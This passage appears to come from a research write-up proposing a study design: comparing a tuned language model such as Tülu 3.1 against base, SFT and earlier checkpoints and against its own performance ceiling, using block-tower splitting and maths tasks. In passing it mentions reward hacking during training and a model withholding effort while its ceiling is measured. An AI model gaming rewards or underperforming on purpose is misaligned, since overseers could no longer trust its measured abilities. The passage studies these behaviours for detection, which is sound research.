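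| Earlier checkpoint | What did a particular stretch of training change? | Everything learned before the checkpoint, and any coverage already lost | To find out when gains, lost coverage or reward hacking appeared, at intervals chosen in advance |
| The model's own ceiling | Does the model do as well as it can on this score? | How the model acquired its abilities, and any effort it also withholds while the ceiling is measured | To test whether the model maximizes a named score |

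### A study with three references and a ceiling

A single study could make all four comparisons on the same prompts. Tülu 3.1 would suit this study because all three references exist for it. The base model should get worked examples. The SFT model would serve as the instruct reference, although it learned mostly from finished models' outputs.

Each task should have a score that a program can calculate and a best answer that it can find. Splitting blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible meets both conditions. Twelve blocks can be split in 2,047 ways, and a program can check them all. A set of mathematics problems would add a pass-or-fail task closer to the usual benchmarks.

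The study needs 1,000 answers per prompt from each reference on 200 prompts, for a total of 600,000 reference answers. This is enough to estimate values up to about 7 rank bits on each prompt. For each reference, the researchers would report the gain in average score, the rank bits alongside the reference's score against itself, the KL divergence and the exchange rate.

The ceiling is harder to measure, so the study should set an upper and a lower limit for it. The best possible answer gives the upper limit. The lower limit would be the tested model's best performance without outside help. To find it, the researchers would test conditions such as doing the subtasks separately, having more room to reason, receiving encouragement, or choosing for itself among several attempts. They should use half the prompts to choose the best condition and the other half to measure the model's performance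 under it, so that lucky results don't raise the estimate.

If the model's usual score is clearly below the lower limit, the model is not maximizing that score, however many bits it is above the base. If it gives the best possible answer, it has picked the best option on that prompt, even if the checkpoint does too and the rank bits are close to zero. A score between the two limits leaves the question open. On those prompts, the researchers could check that the model can tell a better answer from its own, then show it both and record how often it switches.
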